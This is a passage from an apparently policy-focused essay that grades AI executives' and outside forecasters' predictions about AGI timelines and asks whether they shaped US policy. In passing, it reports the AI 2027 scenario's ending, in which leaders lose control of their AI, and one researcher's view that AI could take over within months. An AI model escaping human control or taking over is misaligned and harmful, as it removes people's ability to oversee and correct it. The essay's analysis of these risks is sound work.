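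The evidence on results is weaker. OpenAI reported that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. In October, its agents finished fewer than half of even the two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Neither figure refutes the claim, since an intern works under supervision, but both concern tasks much shorter than "a few days". The forecast was also OpenAI's goal for its own product, so the company could direct money and staff towards meeting it, which nobody can do for a forecast about the whole economy.

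### Conversation, discoveries and jobs

Amodei made his most successful forecast in an August 2023 interview, which Patel published as *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. He predicted a model that could pass for a well-educated person for an hour. When they met again in February 2026, Patel told Amodei that he had been right, but Patel was unsatisfied because he had expected a system that good to automate large parts of white-collar work. Amodei had warned in 2023 that it might not. He said that speeding up AI research would take something much better than an average person, and that companies would need time to fit even a capable chatbot into their work.

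Other statements in the 2023 interview were less accurate. Amodei didn't expect that training models for longer tasks would take much more computing power. The training he had in mind was reinforcement learning, and in January 2025 he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that companies were rushing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on it.

He also told Patel that in two or three years AI would pose "a real problem" by helping people carry out biological attacks, and then said that the chance "could be 50-50". No single outcome can refute a 50-50 forecast, and he gave no test for what counts as a real problem. The evidence so far is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) found that AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many of 153 novices completed a core set of laboratory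 tasks. But in September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as capable enough to require precautions against its helping with known types of chemical and biological weapons.

It is too early to judge Amodei's predictions about Nobel-level science and mass job losses. Kahn reported him as saying at Davos that AI would do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years (by January 2028) and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five. In an essay published days later and quoted by Axios, Amodei wrote that AI would "disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years". A disrupted job may still exist, and entry-level jobs are only some of all white-collar jobs, so in 2031 the essay's jobs prediction could prove right and the Davos one wrong.

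Other predictions about work have already reached their deadlines, and most have failed. Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produced. The computer scientist Cal Newport judged in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that they had not, although programmers at AI companies might disagree. Emad Mostaque, who founded the company Stability AI, said in 2025 that by 2026 AI would probably do any job on a screen better, faster and more cheaply than a person. Given the result on the Remote Labor Index, that is very unlikely to happen this year.

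Predictions about discoveries were more accurate. In 2025, Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, thought world-class AI mathematicians were likely to appear within a year. That same year, OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. Taylor recorded both predictions before anyone could check them. OpenAI's forecast was too cautious, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was far more than a very small discovery.

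| Said | Who | Claim | Due | Outcome | Who or what decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2023 | Amodei | A model "could" pass for a well-educated person for an hour | Aug 2025 to Aug 2026 | Hit | Patel, interviewing Amodei |
| Aug 2023 | Amodei | AI poses "a real problem" with biological attacks; "could be 50-50" | Aug 2025 to Aug 2026 | Unclear | No agreed test |
| Apr 2024 | Musk | AI "smarter than any one human", "probably" | End of 2025, or April 2026 | Miss | Taylor |
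| Jan 2025 | Altman | AI agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Miss | Newport |
| Mar 2025 | Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | June to Sept 2025 | Miss | Redwood Research, Taylor, ITPro |
| Mar 2025 | Amodei | AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Partly right | Daring Fireball; Cherny, for Anthropic alone |
| 2025 | Schmidt | World-class AI mathematicians "likely" | 2026 | Hit | Riemann proof |
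| 2025 | Mostaque | AI "probably" better, faster and cheaper at any job on a screen | End of 2026 | Miss, barring a surprise in December | Remote Labor Index |
| Oct 2025 | Altman | Automated research intern | Sept 2026 | Hit | OpenAI, grading itself |
| 2025 | OpenAI | AI capable of "very small discoveries" | 2026 | Hit, too cautious | Riemann proof |

Eight of the ten predictions have a reasonably clear outcome; four came true and four did not. The ones that came true were about what a system can do in conversation, in mathematics or in tasks its maker defined. The ones that failed required AI to be good at nearly everything or companies to use it widely. AGI as most of the executives define it also requires AI to be good at nearly everything, so the failed predictions may be the better guide to how accurate their AGI dates will be.

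### Does Amodei's date keep receding?

A forecaster who misses a date can name a new one. If the predicted date moves back a year every year, the forecaster has a receding horizon, and the event is always, say, two years away. Plotting each predicted date against the date of the statement and measuring the slope shows whether this is happening. A slope of 1 means that the horizon recedes a year every year, a slope of 0 means that the predicted date stays the same, and a negative slope means that it is moving earlier.

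Three of Amodei's statements give the points below. The last column takes the middle of each range.

| Statement | Target | Range given | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2023 | Seems like a well-educated person for an hour | Two or three years | February 2026 |
| Jan 2025 | Smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026–2027 | Start of January 2027 |
| Jan 2026 | Powerful AI | "As little as 1–2 years" | July 2027 |

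In the roughly 18 months between Amodei's first two statements, the midpoint of his prediction moved 11 months later. In the next 12 months it moved about 7 months later. On this reading, his predicted date moves back by about 0.6 months for every month that passes.

But the 2023 target was weaker than powerful AI, as Amodei made clear to Patel at the time. That forecast came true roughly on time, so it shouldn't be counted as an early, failed prediction of powerful AI. In the same interview he listed several higher thresholds, including AI taking over research from humans, and suspected that they would "all come within a few years". In January 2026, as Axios quoted him, he wrote that if progress continued it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI was better than humans at essentially everything. His use of the same phrase nearly two and a half years later is the best evidence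 that his predicted date keeps moving later, but "a few years" is too vague to plot.

Without the 2023 statement, only two data points remain, and each is a range. In January 2025 Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost everyone would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A year later he gave one to two years as the short end of a longer range, which means January 2027 to January 2028. Over those 12 months, the early end moved 13 months later, a slope of about 1.1, while the late end moved one month, a slope of about 0.1. Someone who had expected powerful AI in mid-2027 all along could have made both statements. By June 2026, when he wrote of "a year or two longer" of scaling, the late end had also started to move, to mid-2028.

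Even a slope of 1 wouldn't prove that a forecaster was careless or dishonest. Suppose someone believes that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in any given year. Each January they could honestly put the chance of AGI within two years at about 50%, and the graph would have a slope of 1 until AGI arrived. But the more often AGI fails to arrive, the more they should doubt their estimate. If they give even odds for each of four separate two-year periods and AGI arrives in none of them, they have either been too optimistic or had bad luck that had a one in 16 chance of happening. Amodei has not been predicting powerful AI for long enough to be tested this way.

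The other executives don't fit the pattern well either. Hassabis's date moved closer during 2026. Musk's moved closer and then further away. In 2023 he expected superintelligence in five or six years (2028 or 2029), according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Says AI Technology Will Be Smarter Than ‘Any Human’*. In April 2024 he moved the date up to the end of 2025, and in 2025 he delayed it by a year.

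### Ten years of self-driving cars

Musk has made a much longer series of promises about self-driving Teslas, all with roughly the same target. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In May 2017 he said that drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years. In February 2019 he was certain that full self-driving would be ready that year. In 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023 he predicted it by the end of the same year. In April 2025 he was confident that people in many American cities would be able to sleep in their Teslas by the end of that year.

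Nine years and four months passed between the first of these statements and the last, while the predicted date moved eight years, from December 2017 to December 2025, a slope of 0.86. The slope is slightly below 1 only because Musk shortened his timelines. In 2015 he said the car was two years away, and later he usually said it was less than a year away.

Tesla's cars did eventually begin to drive themselves. The company opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee on board to watch for trouble, and by November 2026 it was running cars with no employee on board in eight cities in Texas and Florida. Owners of ordinary Teslas still have to supervise the software. Some of Musk's short-range promises also came true. In June 2025 a car drove itself from the factory to a customer's house by the date he had given, and in April 2026 Tesla started producing a taxi without a steering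 wheel as planned, though very slowly. Like OpenAI's intern, these were limited goals a few months ahead, and his own company controlled most of the work.

The series shows that a chief executive with the best engineers and private data can be wrong about his own product, in the same direction, for most of a decade. Tesla investors sued, claiming that Musk's timelines had misled them, but in September 2024 a judge dismissed the case after accepting the company's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", vague optimism of the kind companies often express. A government that receives a forecast from an AI company should remember that the forecaster may face no penalty for being wrong.

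Musk's record on self-driving cars is much weaker evidence about Amodei's, Altman's or Hassabis's forecasts than about his own. One man's habits aren't evidence of another's, and people know about Musk's promises largely because they failed so often. A self-driving car also has to be safe in rare situations on public roads and get regulators' approval, while an AI company could have powerful AI in its data centre before it was reliable enough for anyone else to use. Most of the executives' dates refer to that earlier moment. The comparison applies better to forecasts of AI's effects on jobs or armies, where reliability and permission matter as much as they do for cars.

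### What so few predictions can support

Four of the eight predictions with clear results were correct, but eight is too few to estimate anyone's accuracy. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate would run from about 16% to 84%. The predictions also come from six sources, and no executive has more than two clear results.

They aren't a random sample either. People remember bold predictions, and Taylor points out that those who make notable claims about the near future tend to expect the most from AI. She graded twelve predictions about 2025, mostly by people who don't run AI companies. One was correct, one was partly correct, nine overestimated AI, and one, her own, underestimated it. An executive who predicted little progress and was right would probably not appear in such a list.

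Vague wording weakens the sample further. Six of the ten claims in the table contain "could", "may" or "probably", and a forecaster who says that something may happen is hardly wrong if it doesn't. Stated odds would be better because they allow a test of calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. But AGI will arrive at most once, and it takes about two dozen predictions made with 90% confidence to distinguish a forecaster who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time.

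The sample is enough to rule out extreme views. OpenAI underestimated what AI would discover in 2026, so the companies don't always exaggerate. Inside knowledge doesn't make an executive reliable either, since Amodei was wrong about code at his own company and was slow to admit it.

The misses also give a rough idea of how late such forecasts can be. Redwood Research expected AI to be writing 90% of Anthropic's code in 9 to 15 months, nearly three times as long as the predicted 3 to 6. If the forecast Amodei made in January 2026 is late by the same factor, powerful AI would arrive around the start of 2030. If it is as accurate as his 2023 forecast about conversation, powerful AI would arrive by early 2028. Two cases are too few to show which is more likely, but a government could reasonably plan for both.

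Some predictions that failed in 2025 came true or nearly true soon afterwards. One that Taylor graded was that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The best model had reached only half that score by then, but another came within a point of 75% by November 2026. Another prediction gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2025. A rival company's model helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, eleven months after the deadline. Both forecasts had missed their dates, but a strategist who dismissed them in January 2026 would have badly misjudged the year ahead.

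More short-range predictions would help. Redwood would like Anthropic to predict what its models will be able to do in the next three to twelve months, in terms that outsiders can check. It promises to praise executives who make such predictions, because criticism of the misses could discourage them from being specific. Anthropic had told the White House to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and Redwood worried in 2025 that the company would be slow to admit it if this forecast proved wrong. The forecast comes due within months. Amodei's June essay already implied that powerful AI would arrive later than forecast, since it referred to a further "year or two" of scaling.

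## What other forecasters say, and how they have erred

Forecasters who don't run AI companies have mostly expected AGI later than the executives do, sometimes by more than twenty years. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive who writes about technology, compared the first results of a large expert panel with the companies' statements. The companies' leaders expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the typical expert expected much slower progress. But the outsiders have made large mistakes too, and in recent years they have mostly underestimated AI, so their dates aren't a reliable substitute for an official who distrusts the companies. In November 2026 some of them moved their dates to within a year or two of the executives'.

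### Surveys, panels and prediction markets

The best-known outside estimate comes from AI researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023, asking nearly the same questions as in 2016 and 2022 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The respondents' answers are the source of the 2047 date for machines that outperform humans at every task, which had been 2060 in the 2022 survey. Sarma and colleagues note that the date for the full automation of labour moved even further, from 2164 to 2116.

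Few of the researchers would have written down 2047. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts drew a smooth curve through each person's three points and combined the curves, and the combined curve crosses 50% in 2047. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* A group's forecast can also move because its members have changed, a problem that *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) avoids by following individuals. New respondents may explain part of the 13-year shift, but ChatGPT also came out between the two surveys, which gave everyone a reason to reconsider their forecasts.

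The survey is now three years old, but scholars still rely on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, written in the autumn of 2026, cites the 2047 date on its first page.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer project, in which the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed the same people since June 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. It also includes "superforecasters", most of whom earned the name by predicting geopolitical events unusually well in earlier tournaments.

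The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts that its panel made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks and at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date on the same assumption was 2047.

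The 2050 date therefore assumes that AGI arrives this century. If we allow for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance by the late 2050s. They also imply about a 20% chance by 2039, which is high enough to take seriously. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of two separate answers.

The panel's definition makes its date later, because it excludes a system that exists only in its maker's data centre and one that is brilliant at most jobs but poor at a few. An executive who expects powerful AI in 2027 could, without contradiction, expect the panel's version some years later. But different definitions alone can't easily explain a gap of 23 years.

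The question is also about what the panel will later agree on, and this kind of wording has already led to a reporting error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported panellists' guesses about how the panel would vote as though they were the chances of the events themselves. The institute corrected this after readers pointed it out.

The panel surveys the same people each time, so its results can show whether they have changed their minds. In 2025 and again in 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over those nine months of very fast AI progress, the average rating rose only a little, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

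Users of Metaculus, a website that collects public forecasts and scores their accuracy, expect AGI much earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that their median forecast was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. Scoring a forecast requires a clear way to judge whether the event has happened, so the site has to define AGI as a list of tests. Its main question requires one system to pass a long Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. That is probably easier than outperforming good professionals in every office job, though most other definitions leave out physical tasks like assembling the car. Sarma and colleagues think forecasting sites give earlier dates than surveys because their targets are narrower.

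### "AI 2027" and its revisions

The best-known outside forecast to agree with the executives was *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and had written an earlier year-by-year forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader might take the earlier forecast for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history".

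The title of AI 2027 was easy to misread. According to Alexander, 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, while Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his colleagues' medians were later still. AGI can't arrive before today but could arrive very late, so the most likely year usually comes before the median. Kokotajlo and his colleagues could honestly set the scenario in 2027 and still think that AGI would probably come later.

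During 2025 they pushed their dates back, and by the end of the year Kokotajlo expected AGI around 2030. The main reason was a new model of AI progress that the project released in December. It assumed that, until coding was fully automated, AI would speed up research less than the authors had thought.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the project's own estimate, the speed-up AI gave to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted.

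In April 2026 Kokotajlo brought his median forecast for an "automated coder" forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is a system good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The project's model depended on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored above the trend on that measure.

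In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved the dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and added a method they preferred. It estimates how much AI speeds up engineers' work, because nobody knew what length of task AI would have to complete before it could replace a company's engineers, or whether any length would be enough. If engineers work 1.2 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.2, and the method projects how quickly that gain doubles. Going from 1.2 times as fast to five times as fast would raise the gain from 0.2 to 4, which takes between four and five doublings.

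The largest change came in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR used an index that combines many tests of AI ability, and 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on the index, up from about 15. METR estimated the new rate at 1.9 times the old one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that by October 2026 AI's own help with research accounted for about 80% of the extra speed.

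Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI progress was now about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Adding 80% of the extra speed of 0.9, or about 0.7, to a baseline of 1 gives this figure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

All the authors now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. At that point a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In late 2025 they moved their dates later because they had become less confident that AI would speed up research early. They have now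 moved the dates earlier, mainly because METR's estimate suggests that this early speedup has happened.

They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Keeping only the runs of their old model that matched METR's estimate gave a median date of February 2027. Extending the recent trend without further acceleration gave July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on information from Anthropic.

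A lot depends on a single estimate from METR. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. At 1.1, AI's contribution would be barely noticeable. METR also concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but it removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report. Most of the tests have clear goals and checkable answers, and AI does best at that kind of work.

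The project's own figures are also hard to reconcile. In February it estimated that AI was speeding up research far less than in the scenario, and in November it put the speedup five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI research changed remarkably in nine months or at least one estimate is badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues admit they cannot firmly explain why their model missed the acceleration.

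Other people changed their forecasts after reading METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026) records in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who made a well-known argument in 2018 that AI would improve gradually, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz adds that there are many sceptics. That month Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Forecasts revised because of the same report aren't independent, so several of them may amount to one new piece of evidence.

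| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Oct 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | One system passes a set list of tests | About 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Apr–May 2026 | AI on sale beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if it happens this century |
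| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens this century |
| AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Sentinel | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |

### Too early about AGI, too late about tests

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and every predicted date that has passed was too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" a man could do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved "within a generation".

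In a 2015 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AGI would arrive. They found that experts' forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions", as Sarma and colleagues quote them. Forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were writing, which is near enough to be interesting but far enough away for the forecaster to avoid embarrassment. Sarma and colleagues caution that this pattern comes from a small dataset.

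The cautious panels fit the pattern in this history rather well. In 2023 the AI researchers' date was 24 years away, and in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts also chose a date 24 years away. People often use this history against the executives, who don't fit the pattern because they predict AGI within a few years. The panels aren't necessarily wrong, but a government can't assume that a distant date comes from more careful thought.

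Forecasts of specific abilities have tended to err the other way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on global risks. When the institute reviewed the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

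| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the whole set would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on the same general improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The participants weren't pessimistic about every technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

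Later forecasters kept underestimating AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his own forecasts along with other people's. In August 2025 Todd, who had already argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September of that year. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

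Similarly, in the institute's 2026 survey, the panel's median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had already reached 3.1 hours.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether a recent acceleration would last, so he predicted something between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also thought of test scores as rising by equal steps. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a low score can be closer to a high one than it seems.

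According to Todd, company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to eighteen months would have done well. Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, but Todd notes that he and most others were right to expect no large effect yet on economic growth or employment.

The two kinds of error are compatible. A test measures one ability, and its makers usually choose something just beyond current models. AGI requires every important ability, so it arrives only when the last one does. Suppose it needs ten abilities and each has a 90% chance of arriving by 2030. If the chances were independent, the probability of having all ten by then would be 35%. A forecaster could underestimate progress on nine of them and still predict AGI too early by overlooking the tenth. In practice the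 chances aren't independent, because a better model tends to improve at many things at once. The more general those improvements are, the less the failed forecasts of the 1960s justify scepticism about current ones.

### Whether accuracy on short questions carries over

The 2022 tournament gives governments little reason to adopt the AGI dates of the people who were best at the short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI, and found correlations close to zero, so the short-term results gave little reason to trust long-term optimists more than pessimists, or the reverse. Superforecasters and experts were also almost equally accurate across all the short-term questions, although the experts did better on AI.

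Sarma and colleagues give several reasons why a good record on short-term questions may not carry over to AGI. Forecasters can learn from their results on these questions, but AGI can arrive only once, so they have no earlier results to learn from. Short-term questions, such as whether a model will score above 90% on a named test, also have clear answers, while people may look at the same system and disagree about whether it is AGI. Superforecasters usually lack deep knowledge of AI, and most AI researchers lack forecasting skill. There is no evidence yet on which matters more for predicting AGI.

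The researchers' forecasts of results on AI tests were less wrong, which is some reason to trust them more. But they could have done better because people who work in a fast-moving field expect fast progress. That expectation makes forecasts more accurate while the trend continues, and could mislead the researchers about AGI if it stops.

### Which signals RAND trusts

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues rate three signals as highly robust: growth in training compute, investment in AI, and the direction forecasts have moved. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. They rate the continuation of scaling laws as moderately robust, because a change in how developers build or test models could break the pattern. Specific dates for AGI and forecasts of its economic effects get the lowest rating.

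Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Biological Anchors* model shows the problem with forecasting specific dates. Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain performs and when developers could afford to train an AI on a comparable scale, and arrived at a median date of around 2050. Analysts using similar models with newer trends get dates around 2030. Both results depend on the brain's computation, for which estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and on the assumption that matching it would be enough for AGI.

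Sarma and colleagues use "robust" to rate how consistent and independent the signals are, and they warn that the ratings don't measure how well a signal predicts a date. Even the signals' independence is doubtful, because investment partly follows the companies' own forecasts, and surveys and prediction markets respond to the same new models. The forecasts also haven't moved steadily in one direction. In 2025 Kokotajlo made his dates later, before making them earlier in 2026. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to be independent of the companies whose futures they predict, though they say models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of their report.

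Their claim about the longer trend is better supported. Five years ago forecasts of 2050 or later were common, and forecasts of 2030 are now unremarkable. They add that for decision-makers the difference between 2027 and 2030 is "a distinction of limited operational consequence". That is true for hiring experts or learning to test AI systems, which a government should begin now in either case. It is much less true for a treaty, because three extra years could be enough to negotiate a narrow one.

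## Whether the predictions changed American policy

Even an inaccurate forecast can change policy if officials believe it. American officials have heard the executives' forecasts. Anthropic sent one to the White House in 2025, and Altman has discussed the pace of AI with officials there. Showing that the forecasts changed what the government did is harder, because the United States already had other reasons to want better AI than China's.

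If an official cited a forecast as the reason for a decision, that would be some evidence of influence, but politicians often cite whatever supports a decision they have already made. A decision timed to a forecast, such as an order to secure the main AI laboratories against Chinese spies before 2027, would be more convincing. The best evidence would be a choice that requires a major sacrifice and makes sense only if AGI is near.

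An official who expects AGI in 2027 would talk about winning a race, cut regulation and encourage new data centres. So would one who simply wants American companies to beat Chinese ones in an important industry, which means these actions don't show what an official believes about AGI. Only the official who expects AGI in 2027 would have a strong reason to stop companies from publishing their best models or to give up profitable sales to China.

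### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, urged the government to adopt the AI companies' goal of building AGI. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. The commission defined AGI as systems that would be at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

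The commission's argument was based on rivalry with China and would apply whether AGI arrived in 2027 or 2045. It judged the two countries to be "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as AI that surpassed anything China had created. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and adviser to the head of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

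Even so, the recommendation is probably the clearest sign that the companies' ideas had reached Washington. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security, so the commission would have looked for ways to compete with China in any year. It put AGI first among its recommendations in the year that Aschenbrenner and Amodei published their essays. Without the companies' talk of AGI, it would probably still have proposed a race with China, but it might have chosen a different goal.

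Two commissioners discussed the proposal with Axios (2025) the following February, when both parties were keen to outcompete China and neither Congress nor the new administration planned to regulate AI much. Congress apparently never funded the programme. The nearest thing to it is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 with an order that invoked the Manhattan Project. He told the Department of Energy and the national laboratories to work with technology companies and universities to turn government data into scientific discoveries. Beaumont (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, connected the order to Trump's push to make AI the engine of the American economy. The Genesis Mission applies AI to science, so it would be useful even if AGI never arrived.

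### What two officials believed

Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's special adviser on AI, told Ezra Klein of The New York Times in March 2025 that extraordinarily capable AI would quite likely arrive during Trump's second term. He was less sure that it would match people at almost every cognitive task that soon, though he expected something like it. The newspaper's headline, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, was more definite than Buchanan was.

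Buchanan expected such systems within a particular four-year period. He also thought that national security required the United States to lead, because they would have great military and intelligence value. But he had left office in January, and the interview is better evidence of what one senior official believed than of why the Biden administration acted. The administration's best-known measure against Chinese AI, the chip controls of October 2022, came ten months before Amodei gave Patel his first forecast. Biden's officials may have reached similar expectations on their own, but the controls could not have been a response to the executives' later predictions.

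In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario forecast. Douthat asked whether the government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on while the United States stopped. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, American leaders keep going for the same reason and lose control of their AI.

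Vance took the scenario seriously enough to read it, but his answer depended on what China would do and would have been the same whatever the predicted date. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that by September 2026 he was praising the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

### Which race the Action Plan was about

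The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. Anthropic's March recommendations for the plan had forecast powerful AI by early 2027, so that forecast was available to the officials who drafted it. AGORA's archive copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives no date for AGI in its long first part, on innovation.

In that part, the White House wrote that the United States must have the most powerful AI systems and also lead the world in applying them. It considered the main obstacle to be "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large organisations, and not necessarily a lack of good models. This is close to Ding's view that using a technology widely matters more than inventing it. A government that expected a "country of geniuses" within two years would presumably have worried more about who would build it.

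The plan's support for open-weight models, which anyone in the world can download and modify, is even harder to reconcile with a short timeline. The White House wanted good American open models because they could become global standards in business and research, which would give them "geostrategic value". Publishing American models makes sense as a way to win customers and influence, but it also helps China catch up, which would undermine an attempt to gain a decisive lead in AGI. Officials may have assumed that companies would keep their best models private, but the plan left that choice to each developer.

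Some parts of the plan do show concern about more advanced AI. The White House wanted intelligence agencies to collect information on important foreign AI projects, and the Pentagon's research agency to study how to understand and control AI models. It also wanted the Labor Department to plan for a range of possible effects on jobs. Sarma and colleagues recommend steps like these regardless of when AGI might arrive.

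Much of the rest is economic policy. The plan called on agencies to repeal rules that held AI back, in line with a January 2025 order to cut regulation across the economy. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Genesis Mission lists the plan alongside orders on AI education, exports of American AI and "woke AI" in government. Rivalry with China and hopes for economic growth therefore best explain the Action Plan, and nothing in its first part depends on AGI being near.

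### The order that followed Mythos

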